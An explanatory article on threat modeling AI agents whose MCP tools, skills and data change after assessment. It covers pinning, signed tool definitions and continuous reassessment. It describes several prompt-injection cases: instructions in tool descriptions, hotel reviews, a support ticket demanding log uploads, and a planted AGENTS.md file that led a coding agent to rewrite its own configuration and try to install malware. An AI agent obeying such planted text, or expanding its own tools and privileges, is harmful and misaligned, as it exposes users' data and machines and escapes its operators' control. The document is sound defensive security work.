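# Threat modeling agents whose tools and data sources are chosen at runtime

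## Why an agent that adds tools has no fixed attack surface

In security engineering, threat modeling means working out, usually before a system goes into use, what the system consists of, who might attack it and how, and what would stop them. Engineers use the resulting document, called a threat model, to decide where to put defences, and organisations often rely on it when deciding whether to approve a system.

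An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search, a file read or a payment. The model reads the user's request, picks a tool, reads what comes back, and picks again until it has finished. Many agents can gain tools after somebody has assessed them, and most do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. Programs called tool servers, which run on the user's own machine or somewhere on the internet, offer tools to agents through it. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, put downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, against a little over 90 million in November 2025. (Automated build systems download the same package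 again and again, so this is a poor count of users, but the growth is plain.)

### What a threat model contains

Threat modeling usually begins with a data-flow diagram, which shows the people, programs and data stores in a system, with arrows for the data that moves between them. Trust boundaries cross the arrows wherever data passes from one party's control to another's. The analyst then lists the attackers and what each can do, and checks which categories of threat apply to each element of the diagram. The best-known set of categories is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (doing something and being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). A system's attack surface is the set of points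 where an attacker can put something in or get something out.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists five kinds of attacker for a system built around a language model: an outsider who can only talk to the agent, someone who controls a web page or document the agent will read, a supplier of a rigged plugin or package, an insider, and someone who has taken over an outside service the agent relies on. They threaten the data the agent can reach, its credentials, the machines it runs on and the integrity of its behaviour. A graph then traces the steps from attacker to harm, for example from a web page with hidden instructions, to a command the model issues, to an altered file. The analyst marks the steps where a defence could stop the attack.

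Suppose a company builds a staff assistant and asks its security team to assess it. The assistant has three tools: a search over internal documents, a calendar that can send invitations only to colleagues, and a writer that saves files into one internal folder. The team draws a trust boundary around the company and the firm that hosts the model, and finds that no data flow crosses it. Everything the model reads comes from employees, and no tool can send data outside the boundary. A dishonest employee might still get the assistant to show a document to the wrong colleague, so the team checks the search permissions before signing off. The work is sound, but it is a point-in-time assessment, meaning that its findings describe the system as it was on one date.

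Threat modeling depends on the team knowing the system's parts. A team using STRIDE asks questions about each component in the diagram, so the analysis doesn't cover a component added later. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, find the same assumption in code review. Reviewers and scanning tools can assess an ordinary program before release because its source code determines what it can do. An agent's behaviour depends on the task and the data it encounters, so nobody can list in advance the sequence of tools it will call.

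*SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), another survey, compares the suppliers of ordinary programs with those of agents. In an ordinary program, a line such as `import numpy` resolves to one particular file before deployment, so the program's suppliers form a finite list that somebody can check. An agent picks up documents and tools while it runs, so the survey calls its supply chain "non-enumerable".

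Ordinary software probably doesn't have a fixed attack surface either, since it has had plugins for decades. But agents do seem to differ in who adds the connections. Connecting two systems used to take engineers, who read the interface specification, reviewed its security and wrote the connector. With MCP, as Errico and colleagues point out, end users make the connection themselves. Developers who change ordinary software can revisit its threat model when they ship the change, but an employee can connect a new server to an agent without anyone on the development team knowing.

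### How an agent gets a tool over MCP

The details of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) determine what an assessor can observe and when. The current version is dated 2026-07-28, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next. Most of the following sequence comes from the specification's page on tools, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

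1. Someone gives the client, the part of the agent's software that handles MCP, the address of a server or a command that starts one locally. Earlier versions then opened a session with a handshake. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers retired both in July: every request now carries its own protocol version and client details. A client can call `server/discover` first to learn what the server supports, or skip that step.
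2. The client sends the request `tools/list`. The server returns a tool description for each tool: a name, a text about what the tool does, and the format of its inputs.
3. The agent's software places these descriptions in the model's context, which is the text that the model reads before it produces anything. From this point the server operator's words sit beside the user's.
4. The model chooses a tool on the strength of the user's request and the descriptions.
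5. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the inputs that the model has filled in. The server runs the tool, and the client adds the result to the context, where it can influence the next choice.
6. If the list changes later, the server should send a notice to clients that have subscribed to such notices. The client then requests the list again.

Steps 3 and 5 are where prompt injection can occur, meaning that the model follows text from an outside source as if it were an instruction. The text may come from the description of a tool that nobody has called yet.

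Most of the safeguards in this sequence are recommendations. A person *should* be able to deny a tool call, the application *should* show which tools the model has, and the server *should* send a notice when the tool list changes. Only clients that asked for the notice receive it. The notice, `notifications/tools/list_changed`, doesn't include what changed, so a client has to compare the new list with a saved copy of the old one to find out. Under the specification, the tool list "MAY change over time", and nothing on the tools page requires a client to ask the user again when a description changes. A tool's definition has no field for a version number or for a fingerprint of the code behind it. The draft on the Model Context Protocol site keeps these rules, so the March version may well keep them too.

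In practice, servers don't always send the tool-change notices described in the specification, and clients don't always act on them. Before July, *tool resynchronization*, a developer documentation page from the e-commerce platform BigCommerce, warned that agents would get no signal when its tool list changed and would find out only when they next fetched the list or a call failed. In a forum thread titled *MCP*, users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported that the server sent the notice but the client did nothing with it.

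The July version partly fixes this. Each tool list now has a lifetime, after which a client should treat its copy as stale; the specification's example is five minutes. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), lists also no longer vary between connections. That seems to rule out one trick from the Cursor thread, in which a server shows a single tool at first and reveals the rest once the agent asks for them. But lists may still vary with the caller's credentials, so an assessor who takes the inventory with a test account may record fewer tools than a manager's agent will later receive.

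When the protocol had sessions, the start of a session was a natural time to fetch the tool list and compare it with the approved list. The protocol no longer has sessions, so anyone who wants this check has to build it into the client.

### Registries, skills, search and web pages

Registries are public or private catalogues where people find and install tool servers, plugins and skills. MCP has had an official one, in preview, since September 2025, but a listing there is weak evidence that a server is safe. Errico and colleagues report that publishers only have to prove that they own a code repository or a web domain, and that nobody reviews the code or scans it for malware. When they wrote, the workplace chat service Slack had no official MCP server, but the Python package index offered both `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`, and neither name indicated that the package was unofficial.

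Skills are a newer kind of addition. *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of them as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that the model can load when it needs them. *Claude Skills & Agent Skills Explained* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the size of an idle skill as about 100 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Idle skills are this small because only their names and short descriptions enter the model's context at first, and the full text follows when a task calls for it, according to an account from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP. Skills are awkward for a threat model because they are outside text that the model is *supposed* to follow.

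At first, people copied skills onto their own machines, where each copy stayed the same until somebody replaced it. That is changing quickly. Microsoft's *Discover Agent Skills from MCP servers in .NET* (2026) describes agents that pull skills from a server on demand, so a central team can publish a new skill to every agent in an organisation without redeploying any of them. Cloudflare (2026) began serving its skills this way in October. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced the same arrangement for Claude as a public beta on 24 November.

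In *Skills over MCP* (2026), the developer Yahhi describes moving two servers to the new method and finding that his local copy of a skill lacked two rules he had since added to the server's copy. He deleted the local copy. An edit on the server now reaches every user within five minutes, the cache time he chose. This is a clear gain for a developer, but it means that the text an assessor read last week may no longer be in use. The extension does give her a fixed reference, because each skill comes with a manifest of cryptographic hashes, one for each file. According to the German trade site KIberblick's *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit* (2026), an approval applies to exactly that manifest. Ordinary MCP tool definitions have no equivalent manifest.

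The agent can also search for tools itself. Yang and colleagues describe discovery as turning a plain-language intention into the identifier of a particular tool, commonly by finding tool descriptions with a similar meaning. Whoever writes the descriptions therefore has some influence over the match. The US National Security Agency reports in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that some systems resolve tool names automatically from public registries or local modules, and that attackers have exploited name clashes to get their own code loaded. MCP doesn't require tool names to be unique across servers, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the client has to tell them apart.

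Web pages are also becoming a source of tools. An explainer on Aleinikov's site describes WebMCP, through which Chrome turns a website into an MCP server for agents. An agent using WebMCP could encounter new tools on any page it opens, with no installation step for anyone to review.

### Four kinds of later change

Admission is when somebody first reviews, approves and enables a tool. The staff assistant's three tools were admitted together. Four kinds of events can happen after admission, and they differ in who acts and what traces they leave.

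A user can add a tool. A week after the assessment, an employee connects the assistant to a travel-booking server. The server returns hotel descriptions and guest reviews written by outsiders, and it sends requests to outside companies. Both of the security team's main findings are now false, because outside text reaches the model and data can leave the company, for instance in the hotel's special-requests box. The document search, the calendar and the folder writer haven't changed, and what the team wrote about each one separately is still true. The change is easy to trace because the client makes the new connection and can record it or prompt an administrator first.

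An agent can find and run a tool that no person chose. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to book a trip to a conference in Berlin. It searches the web for hotels, reads a blog that promises a corporate discount through an outside service, and downloads and runs a software library that the blog recommends. The NSA counts this ability of agents to call new tools at runtime among the risks that established defences do not adequately address. The download may leave a record, but an approval step would have to interrupt the agent in the middle of its task, which its owner hoped to avoid.

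Drift is any change in a tool's description, code, network address or behaviour after the tool has been approved. For example, the supplier of the calendar tool might lift the restriction to internal invitations because another customer asked for it. If the description changes too, a client that compares the tool list with an earlier copy can notice. If only the code on a remote server changes, the list stays the same and the protocol provides no notice. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or new access to data without anyone's approval, through what may be a series of small, well-meant improvements. An attacker can also change a tool deliberately after approval. In a demonstration that the NSA cites, a server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it with a harmful one after its second use. Researchers have begun to measure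 how often approved tools change in practice.

Finally, the data behind an unchanged tool can change. Suppose the document search still runs the code that the security team read, with the same description and permissions. Someone in purchasing, who may not know the agent exists, then saves a supplier's PDF to the document store, and the search begins to return text written by an outsider. Errico and colleagues describe a similar problem at a support desk, where a customer submits a ticket instructing the agent to collect all the logs it can reach, compress them and upload them to an address the customer supplies, supposedly to help with debugging. In both cases the tool works as intended, and every list and hash still matches the approved one.

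This last kind belongs with the others because the assessment depended on it, though it is arguably not about tools and could be left to the general literature on prompt injection. The finding that "everything the model reads comes from employees" was about what people had put in the store up to that day, although it looked like a finding about the document search.

### Counting the combinations

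An assessor who reviews each new tool only on its own can miss harm that comes from a combination of tools. The travel server, for example, did its damage in combination with tools that had been harmless before. The number of single-tool reviews grows in step with the number of tools, but the number of possible combinations grows faster.

An ordered pair of different tools, (A, B), represents the output of A shaping a call to B. Order matters because a hotel review that sets off a document search is a different event from a document that sets off a hotel booking. An agent with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, since each tool's output can shape calls to the *n* − 1 others. Adding a tool to *n* others creates 2*n* new pairs, because the new tool can come first or second with each existing one. A seventh tool therefore raises the count from 30 to 42. The staff assistant went from 6 pairs to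 12, if the travel server counts as a single tool. Real servers usually bring several tools at once, and adding a server with five tools to an agent that has six raises the count from 30 to 110.

These figures count the pairs to review, most of which are harmless. A calendar entry that leads to a file in an internal folder, for example, needs little thought. Counting pairs also misses attacks that take longer routes through several tools. The worrying three-step route in the staff assistant starts with a hotel review containing instructions for the model. The model then searches the company's documents and sends the result out in a booking request. Six tools allow 120 chains of three different tools and seven allow 210, but neither count includes this route because it uses the travel tool twice.

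It is infeasible to analyze every possible tool set in advance. A catalogue of only twenty tools allows 2²⁰ different sets, a little over a million, and Errico and colleagues mention thousands of servers. A tool that causes trouble next month may also not be in any catalogue yet.

An assessor can either keep the set of tools small and known, or look for statements about the system that hold whatever tools are in it. The five main views on the problem differ over which of these to attempt and how. One is to fix the tool set, another to reassess it at every change, a third to restrict where information may flow whatever the tools, a fourth to confine each call, and a fifth to adopt the existing methods for plugins and software packages. All five are attempts to establish something today that will still be true when the agent has tools the assessor has never seen.

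## First view: fix the tool set and pin every version

The most direct way to keep a threat model accurate is to stop the agent's tools from changing. On this view, a threat model holds only for the tools and versions the team assessed, so the agent may use only those. A new tool may well be harmless, but the agent can't use it until someone has checked it.

If a team fixes its tool set and finds that no tool in it can send data outside the company, it doesn't need to guess what people will publish next year, because none of it will run. A program checks each tool by comparing two numbers, so the wording of a tool description can't change the result. Nobody could promise that if a language model decided which tools to trust. There are also few enough combinations for a person to work through. An organisation that forbids everything off its list has a finite set of suppliers again, even though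 Yang and colleagues called an agent's supply chain non-enumerable.

Government agencies tend to favour this view. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes counterparts, recommends that organisations keep a trusted registry of third-party components and restrict agents to a regularly verified list of approved tools and versions. The NSA, which co-wrote that guidance, published its own advice on MCP in May 2026. It advises caution about letting agents discover tools at runtime unless the tool's origin or the agent's authority to use it is also verified. It also recommends an inventory of every deployed agent and tool, with versions and patch history.

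Neither document goes so far as to require a fixed tool set with every version pinned. One advises caution rather than a ban, and the other, from the Five Eyes agencies, calls for several overlapping defences, including an approved list. The agencies also warn that if a list is incomplete or out of date, agents may reach resources and commands they were not meant to have.

### How pinning works

Pinning means allowing only the exact version that somebody approved, identified by a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated number, and finding a different file with the same number would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts, too many to be feasible.

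1. The assessor collects everything about the tool that has to stay the same: its description, the format of its inputs, its code, and the exact versions of the libraries that the code uses.
2. A program puts this material into a standard form. Two descriptions can list the same fields in a different order and mean the same thing, yet have different hashes, so the program first sorts the fields and fixes the spacing and character encoding.
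3. The program computes the hash.
4. The assessor writes an approval record with the tool's name, version, hash and permissions, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who approved the tool and that nobody has edited the record since.
5. The organisation stores the record where the agent can read it but can't write to it.
6. Each time the client is about to load the tool, it puts what it has actually received into the standard form, hashes it, and looks for the result among the approved hashes.
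7. If the hash isn't there, the client refuses the tool and reports the mismatch.

The refusal has to come before the model reads the description, which can itself carry a prompt injection.

With pinning, the client loads a tool *t* only if *H*(*c*(*t*)) ∈ *A*, where *c*(*t*) is the standard form of *t*, *H* is the hash function and *A* is the set of approved hashes. If the team approved *t* and the client later accepts a tool *t′* because its hash matches that of *t*, then *c*(*t′*) = *c*(*t*), unless someone has found two inputs with the same hash. The check does not detect changes to anything that *c* leaves out.

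A safe rule is to hash everything the model will read and everything the machine will execute. An MCP tool's input format can include an explanation of each field, and the model reads those explanations too. If a client hashed only the tool's name and main description, a supplier could rewrite the rest unnoticed.

The security team in the running example assessed three tools together, but an approved list usually consists of individually approved tools, and no team can examine every combination that such a list allows. The team can fix this easily by sorting the hashes of all the tools that one agent may load, hashing the sorted list, and approving the resulting hash. Giving the agent another tool from the approved list then also counts as a change.

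### ETDI: signed and versioned tool definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) developed a version of this scheme for MCP in *ETDI*. Their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface is meant to stop two attacks. In one, an impostor copies the name and description of a well-known tool. In the other, which they call a rug pull, a supplier gets a harmless tool approved and then changes it.

Under ETDI, the supplier signs each tool definition, which contains the tool's description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The client verifies the signature with the supplier's public key and can hide or block any tool that fails. If the client has never seen the tool, or the version number has gone up, it asks the user to approve the tool, then stores the approved version, hash and permissions. If the version number is the same, it compares the hash with the stored one and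 treats a difference as tampering.

ETDI is less strict than this view in two places. When the client detects tampering, it logs this and asks the user, who is probably in the middle of a task, whether to approve the tool anyway. The simplified code in the paper also leaves the handling of older versions to local policy. Read literally, it logs a warning, accepts the older version and records it as the approved one. A supplier, or an attacker who has taken over the supplier's server, could use this to bring back a signed release with a known flaw. An organisation that holds the strict view would refuse the tool in both cases and refer the decision to whoever did the assessment.

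The signature shows that the holder of a certain key published the definition. This stops impostors who don't have the key, but a dishonest supplier can sign a harmful tool as easily as a good one, so the approval is still only as reliable as the review.

Since MCP tool definitions still lack version numbers and signatures, the full scheme works only with suppliers who agree to take part. A client can implement part of it without their cooperation by hashing the unsigned description at approval, storing the hash, and later refusing any description that doesn't match.

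### What a hash covers, and where it stops

For a package that runs on the organisation's own machines, a hash can cover nearly everything that matters. The staff assistant's document search and folder writer could both be such packages. The main gap is code that downloads more code. ASD's ACSC and its partners list tools that load new packages dynamically among the risks of third-party components. A program that downloads the latest release of a library each time it starts may behave differently even though its own hash hasn't changed. So the approved version has to include its libraries or identify each one by hash, and something has to block other downloads.

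Remote services are much harder to pin because the code runs on the supplier's machine and the client receives only a description and results. The client can hash the description and fix the address. Red Hat (2026) warns developers about plugins that pin an MCP server's address, because the operator can still change what the server returns without a commit to the plugin's repository. Such a change triggers no code review or automated test.

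Suppose the staff assistant's calendar is a remote service, and the rule that it invites only colleagues is part of the supplier's code. The team found that no tool can send data out, but half of that finding then depends on code the company can't hash.

Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by letting the signed definition include a hash of the service's interface contract, a formal description of the requests that the service accepts and the replies it gives. If the supplier adds a field to the requests, the hash changes, and the user has to approve a new version. But a supplier can change what the service does without changing the contract. In the paper's example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool begins to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds, while still labelled version 1.0. This new behavior need not appear in the contract. The supplier also writes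 the definition, so a dishonest supplier could change the contract and leave the old hash in place unless the client fetches the contract and computes the hash itself.

The NSA's findings on approval show that current practice falls far short of even this. Many MCP implementations ask for the user's consent before connecting to an account and again before an action, but some have no way to record these approvals. Even where the approval step works, it often doesn't cover later changes to an already trusted server. Defenders of pinning can reply that these clients should attach the approval to a hash instead of to the server. That would catch changed descriptions, but not changes to code running on somebody else's machine.

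An organisation that wants the full guarantee can run its tool servers locally, which the NSA recommends where possible, and always for private data. Some services can't run entirely locally, though. A local copy of a travel server would still have to fetch live hotel prices from outside, and the hash would cover the copy but not the prices.

Another route is attestation, in which a machine gives cryptographic proof of which code it is running. The Five Eyes agencies recommend it for agents. Extending it to remote tools would require suppliers to let customers inspect a build and then to keep running that build, and it's not obvious why most would agree. The NSA's proposal to sign individual MCP messages is easier to adopt, but a signature on a reply can prove only which server sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, not that the server still runs the reviewed code.

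### The travel server under this view

When the employee tries to connect the staff assistant to the travel server, the client finds that the server isn't on the approved list and stops before requesting its tools, so both of the security team's findings stay true.

The employee can then ask for a review. The team would find new flows of outside text and company data, as well as code that it can't pin. It might reject the server or approve it for a second assistant that can't access the document search. Official advice supports the second option. The Five Eyes agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, and the NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. On this view, the team can't add the server to the existing assistant and keep relying on the old assessment.

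Fixing the tool set restricts an agent more if it normally finds its own tools. If asked to book the conference trip to Berlin, such an agent would have to stop at the first unlisted library, and a person would then finish the job or start a review. Supporters of this view accept that limitation because they want to know what runs, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who chose the agent for its ability to find tools.

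Pinning also does nothing about the supplier's PDF in the document store, since the search tool itself hasn't changed.

### Plugin4Shell: pins that nobody checked

On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed, in *Plugin4Shell*, a flaw in how four coding agents (agents that write and run software) installed pinned plugins. The four were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Marketplaces for these agents pin a plugin to a reviewed snapshot of its code, identified by a hash. The agents requested the right snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the repository where a plugin's code is stored could make the request return different code, which the agent would accept as the pinned version without the user having to click anything.

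The agents had loaded the installed code without comparing it with the pin; nobody had broken the hash function. Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), a news report, explains that one extra line can make this comparison and abort if the two differ. A supporter of the view can fairly say that this was a bug in four products and does not undermine the principle of pinning.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that GitHub's documentation described a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the repository. Even a careful assessor who relied on that description would have recorded a false finding. She could have caught the error by testing whether the agent refused a plugin whose contents didn't match its pin. A trusted registry wouldn't have helped, because its entry was correct and the wrong code arrived only when the agent installed the plugin. For this reason, AIR argues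 that no marketplace can fully fix the vulnerability and that the agents' makers have to.

The attacker needs control of the repository, which could come from a stolen account, a change of ownership or an author who turns dishonest. AIR reports that its earlier research found repository takeovers had hijacked 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells a vetted plugin marketplace, so it has an interest in such numbers, but they suggest that such takeovers aren't unusual.

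AIR found the flaw in May and told the four companies in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, released that month. On 12 August, AIR confirmed that OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. When Digital Matters checked on 27 September, it found no fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI for most users without patching it.

Pinning can also keep a flaw in place. None of the nine release notes for the repaired version of Claude Code mentioned this problem. An organisation that had pinned the agent itself and used release notes to decide which updates to review would have seen no reason to leave the vulnerable version. The Five Eyes agencies ask for components that are both approved and up to date. Each update gives a pinned tool a new hash that somebody has to approve, so the amount of work depends on how often tools change.

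### Tools that arrive outside the list

An approved list governs whatever passes through the client that enforces it, but instructions can reach an agent in other ways. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a customer's coding agent that tried to install a known malicious software package on instructions from a file called `AGENTS.md` in the computer's Downloads folder. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped the installation.

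Coding agents read files with that name when they start work in a folder, and treat them as instructions from the project's owner. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it led the agent to rewrite its own configuration, after which an attacker could run code on the machine or steal the user's login token. Forever reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, and showed that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Nobody knows how the file reached this customer.

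A coding agent's tool servers are usually registered in its configuration file, so an agent that can edit the file can add to its own tool set. If the list of approved tools is in that file too, it offers no protection against an agent that follows planted instructions. The list therefore belongs somewhere the agent can't write, under an administrator's control. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly advise that agents should not be able to modify their own privileges.

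With that repair, the case arguably supports the first view. Forever's software recognised the package because it was already known to be malicious, but the campaign behind it had run for roughly two years before anyone caught it. A list of permitted packages would have blocked it at any point in those two years, even though nobody knew what it did, while a list of forbidden packages would not have.

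The instructions are harder to pin. A company could hash its `AGENTS.md` files and refuse unknown ones, but developers edit these files as they work, so every edit would need approval. Which files count as instructions can also change. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that Claude Code began reading `AGENTS.md` only in September, in folders that lack its own kind of instruction file. In August, it would have ignored a stray `AGENTS.md`. An assessor who pins the tools should therefore pin the agent's software too.

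Coding agents raise a deeper problem for this view because most of them have a tool that runs commands on the computer. The approved list has one entry and one hash for that tool, but the agent can use it to write and run a new program or download someone else's, so we can infer very little about what the agent can do from the pinned entry. A supporter of the view would have to replace the command tool with narrow ones, such as a tool that only runs the project's tests, and would lose much of what makes a coding agent useful. The view fits the staff assistant far better because it has only narrow tools.

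### Unapproved use

People can also bypass the list on purpose. After the client refuses the travel server, the employee can install another agent and paste company documents into it. The original assessment is still correct about the staff assistant, but it no longer describes how the company's data moves.

Evidence on how often this happens is thin and comes from companies with something to sell. AIR says that businesses overwhelmingly install plugins and skills from open community marketplaces, but gives no percentage. It also says that a malicious skill it built as a test spread to more than 26,000 agents. Forever Security reports from its own monitoring data that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but elsewhere the same post uses that figure for companies whose employees run such agents at all, which is a much weaker claim. None of these figures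 separates installations that a security team had approved from the rest, so they show that agents are exposed to unreviewed additions but not how many people break a rule.

The NSA recommends that organisations regularly scan their networks for MCP servers running outside approved change control, and compare each scan with the last, because servers may change the ports they listen on. A scan can find a tool server on an office machine, but it will usually miss an employee's connection to a remote server, which looks like ordinary web traffic unless the organisation also inspects or filters outbound traffic.

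## Second view: reassess whenever the tools change

People will keep adding tools to agents because new tools are useful, and a ban drives some people to agents that nobody has assessed. On the second view, a security team should expect additions and keep the threat model up to date. Whenever the agent's tools or data change, the team works out which findings the change affects and redoes only those.

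Even an organisation with a fixed tool set still has to do some of this work, since each update to a pinned tool needs a fresh approval. A team that reassesses quickly can take updates sooner and approve more requests. This view also covers changes that pinning misses, such as the supplier's PDF in the document store or a newly published attack on unchanged tools.

### From software teams to agents

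The idea is older than today's agents. Izar Tarandach, a security architect, introduced continuous threat modeling at the software company Autodesk in 2018. He had developed it earlier at Dell EMC, where the teams were too varied for one method to suit them all. In *Continuous Threat Modeling*, Tarandach (2025) describes how the whole team first builds a baseline threat model using any technique it likes. One or more curators then maintain the document and a queue of findings, while developers consider the security of every "story", a short description of a feature they are about to build. Many stories have no bearing on security and proceed as usual. If a story does raise a security problem, the developer either fixes it and records the fix or adds the problem to the queue for a curator.

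This method works because the people who change the software also write the stories. Employees who connect servers don't write stories, and neither do agents that find their own tools. A team that uses the method on agents therefore needs the client, or another program that can read the tool list, to signal when the tools change.

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, presents MAESTRO, a threat modeling framework for agents. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the "agent ecosystem", where agents meet users and other software. The threats it lists for the top layer include a tampered registry, a rigged discovery mechanism and inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do. One of its principles is continuous monitoring and adaptation. Leath and Huang (2026) made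 the case more strongly in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, calling "threat model drift" the real enemy. They describe how people add tools, edit the agent's standing instructions and install plugins until the original threat model no longer matches the system.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common security flaws, supports the view less directly by maintaining a catalogue of threats to agents in numbered versions. It updated the catalogue to version 1.1 to match its Top 10 for agentic applications, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). A team that recorded which version it used can look up what has been added since.

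*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, goes further and argues that the older methods STRIDE and PASTA (a seven-stage method centred on business risk) can't handle agents because they model architectures as static. This criticism of STRIDE seems unfair, because STRIDE is a set of questions that a team can ask as often as it likes. Tarandach's own course uses it to build the baseline. The criticism does fit teams that ask the questions once and don't revisit the answers.

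There is little research on keeping assessments valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern, with 105 under behaviour and only 14 under validity over time. These counts measure the quantity of research, not its quality. Only one person screened the papers, but the gap is wide enough that a different screener would probably have found it too.

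### The cycle

Applied to an agent, continuous threat modeling is a loop:

1. The team keeps a live inventory of the agent's tools, servers, skills and data sources.
2. A program compares the inventory with the last approved copy, whenever the client fetches a tool list and also on a schedule.
3. If they differ, the program or a person classifies the difference by the assumptions it puts in doubt.
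4. The team redoes the findings that rest on those assumptions.
5. The team retests the agent, and then somebody with the authority to do so accepts the change, restricts it or removes it. The approved copy is updated to match.

The saving comes from step 4, but only if the team has recorded the assumptions behind each finding. When a change puts some assumptions in doubt, the team has to redo every finding that depends on at least one of them.

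For the staff assistant, the assumptions might read as follows:

- A1: The assistant has these three tools and no others.
- A2: The calendar invites only colleagues, and the writer saves only to one internal folder.
- A3: Only employees put documents into the store.
- A4: The document search respects the permissions of the person asking.

The finding that no tool can send data outside the company depends on A1 and A2. The finding that everything the model reads comes from employees depends on A1 and A3. The check of the search permissions depends only on A4. When an employee connects the travel server, A1 becomes false, so the team reassesses both findings and keeps the result of the permissions check.

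The rule works only for assumptions that someone wrote down. A1 is easy to leave out because it seems too obvious to mention in a system whose parts never change. Without A1, the travel server would contradict nothing on the list, since calendar invitations still go only to colleagues and only employees write to the store.

An attack tree is another way to limit the rework. Its root is a harm, such as the theft of a contract, and its branches are the ways an attacker could cause it. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) first assess how bad each harm to an asset would be, then use attack trees to judge how likely it is in a particular deployment. They tried this on a personal assistant built with the agent software OpenClaw and quantified how far network sandboxing and narrower permissions reduce the risk. A new tool usually adds branches without changing the harms, so a team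 could keep its assessment of the harms and redo only the likelihoods.

### Five changes to the staff assistant

A catalogue of known threats helps with classifying. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) compiled one for the Model Context Protocol in *MCP-38*. They divided the protocol into four surfaces (the user's interaction, the client, the messages and the server) and asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each. They then compared the results with existing frameworks and kept only the threats for which they found a documented attack, in a laboratory or in the wild.

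The remaining 38 threats fall into five groups by the kind of remedy they need. Group I covers manipulated names and descriptions; II, instructions hidden in data; III, identity and suppliers; IV, excessive permissions and agents that stray from the user's goal; and V, data leaks and wasted resources. Threat MCP-16, "Rug Pull / Dynamic Behavior Change", is a supplier changing a tool after approval. Grouping threats by remedy helps with triage because it shows a team which checks to run.

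Suppose five things happen to the staff assistant in the month after its assessment, and that its calendar is a remote service.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | MCP-38 groups | Work it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar's supplier rewords the description | How the model chooses between tools | I | Compare old and new text, including invisible characters; rerun the tests of tool choice |
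| The calendar gains an optional field for outside guests | No tool can send data outside | IV, V | Redraw the calendar's data flow; test whether a planted document can make the model fill in the field; block the field or accept it |
| The calendar moves to a host run by another company | Who receives the company's data and login tokens | III | Confirm the move with the supplier by another route; review the new operator; replace the tokens; retest the calendar |
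| An employee connects the travel server | Both main findings | I to V | Review the server; examine the new tool pairs and the longer routes through them; test with instructions hidden in hotel reviews |
| The document search starts to cover a folder of supplier PDFs | Everything the model reads comes from employees | II | Test with instructions hidden in a PDF; check what the other tools could do if the model obeyed them; exclude the folder or accept it |

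The size of a change is a poor guide to the work it needs. The field for outside guests may be one line in the calendar's input format, and the assistant still has three tools and six ordered pairs of tools. But one of those pairs, a document search followed by an invitation, can now send a document outside the company. The fix is also small. The client can remove the optional field before the model sees it and refuse any call that includes it. The assistant can then keep using the calendar and the earlier finding still holds, provided the service invites no outsiders when the field is empty.

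The reworded description exposes a flaw in the original assessment. If the supplier writes the calendar's description, the model was reading an outsider's words from the start, so the finding that it reads only employees' text needed an exception for tool descriptions. Reassessment gives the team a chance to correct such mistakes.

Detecting the changes takes more than one kind of monitor. A client that hashes only descriptions will not detect the new host, so it has to compare addresses as well. The client cannot detect the change to the folder of PDFs, so the document store has to report it, for instance when somebody adds a folder to the search index or gives an outsider write access to one.

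### When the list of threats changes

Threat catalogues also go out of date. *MCP-38* dates from March 2026, before the protocol dropped sessions, so its entry on replay attacks and session hijacking needs review. It also includes only threats backed by evidence, so it omits attacks that nobody had tried by then.

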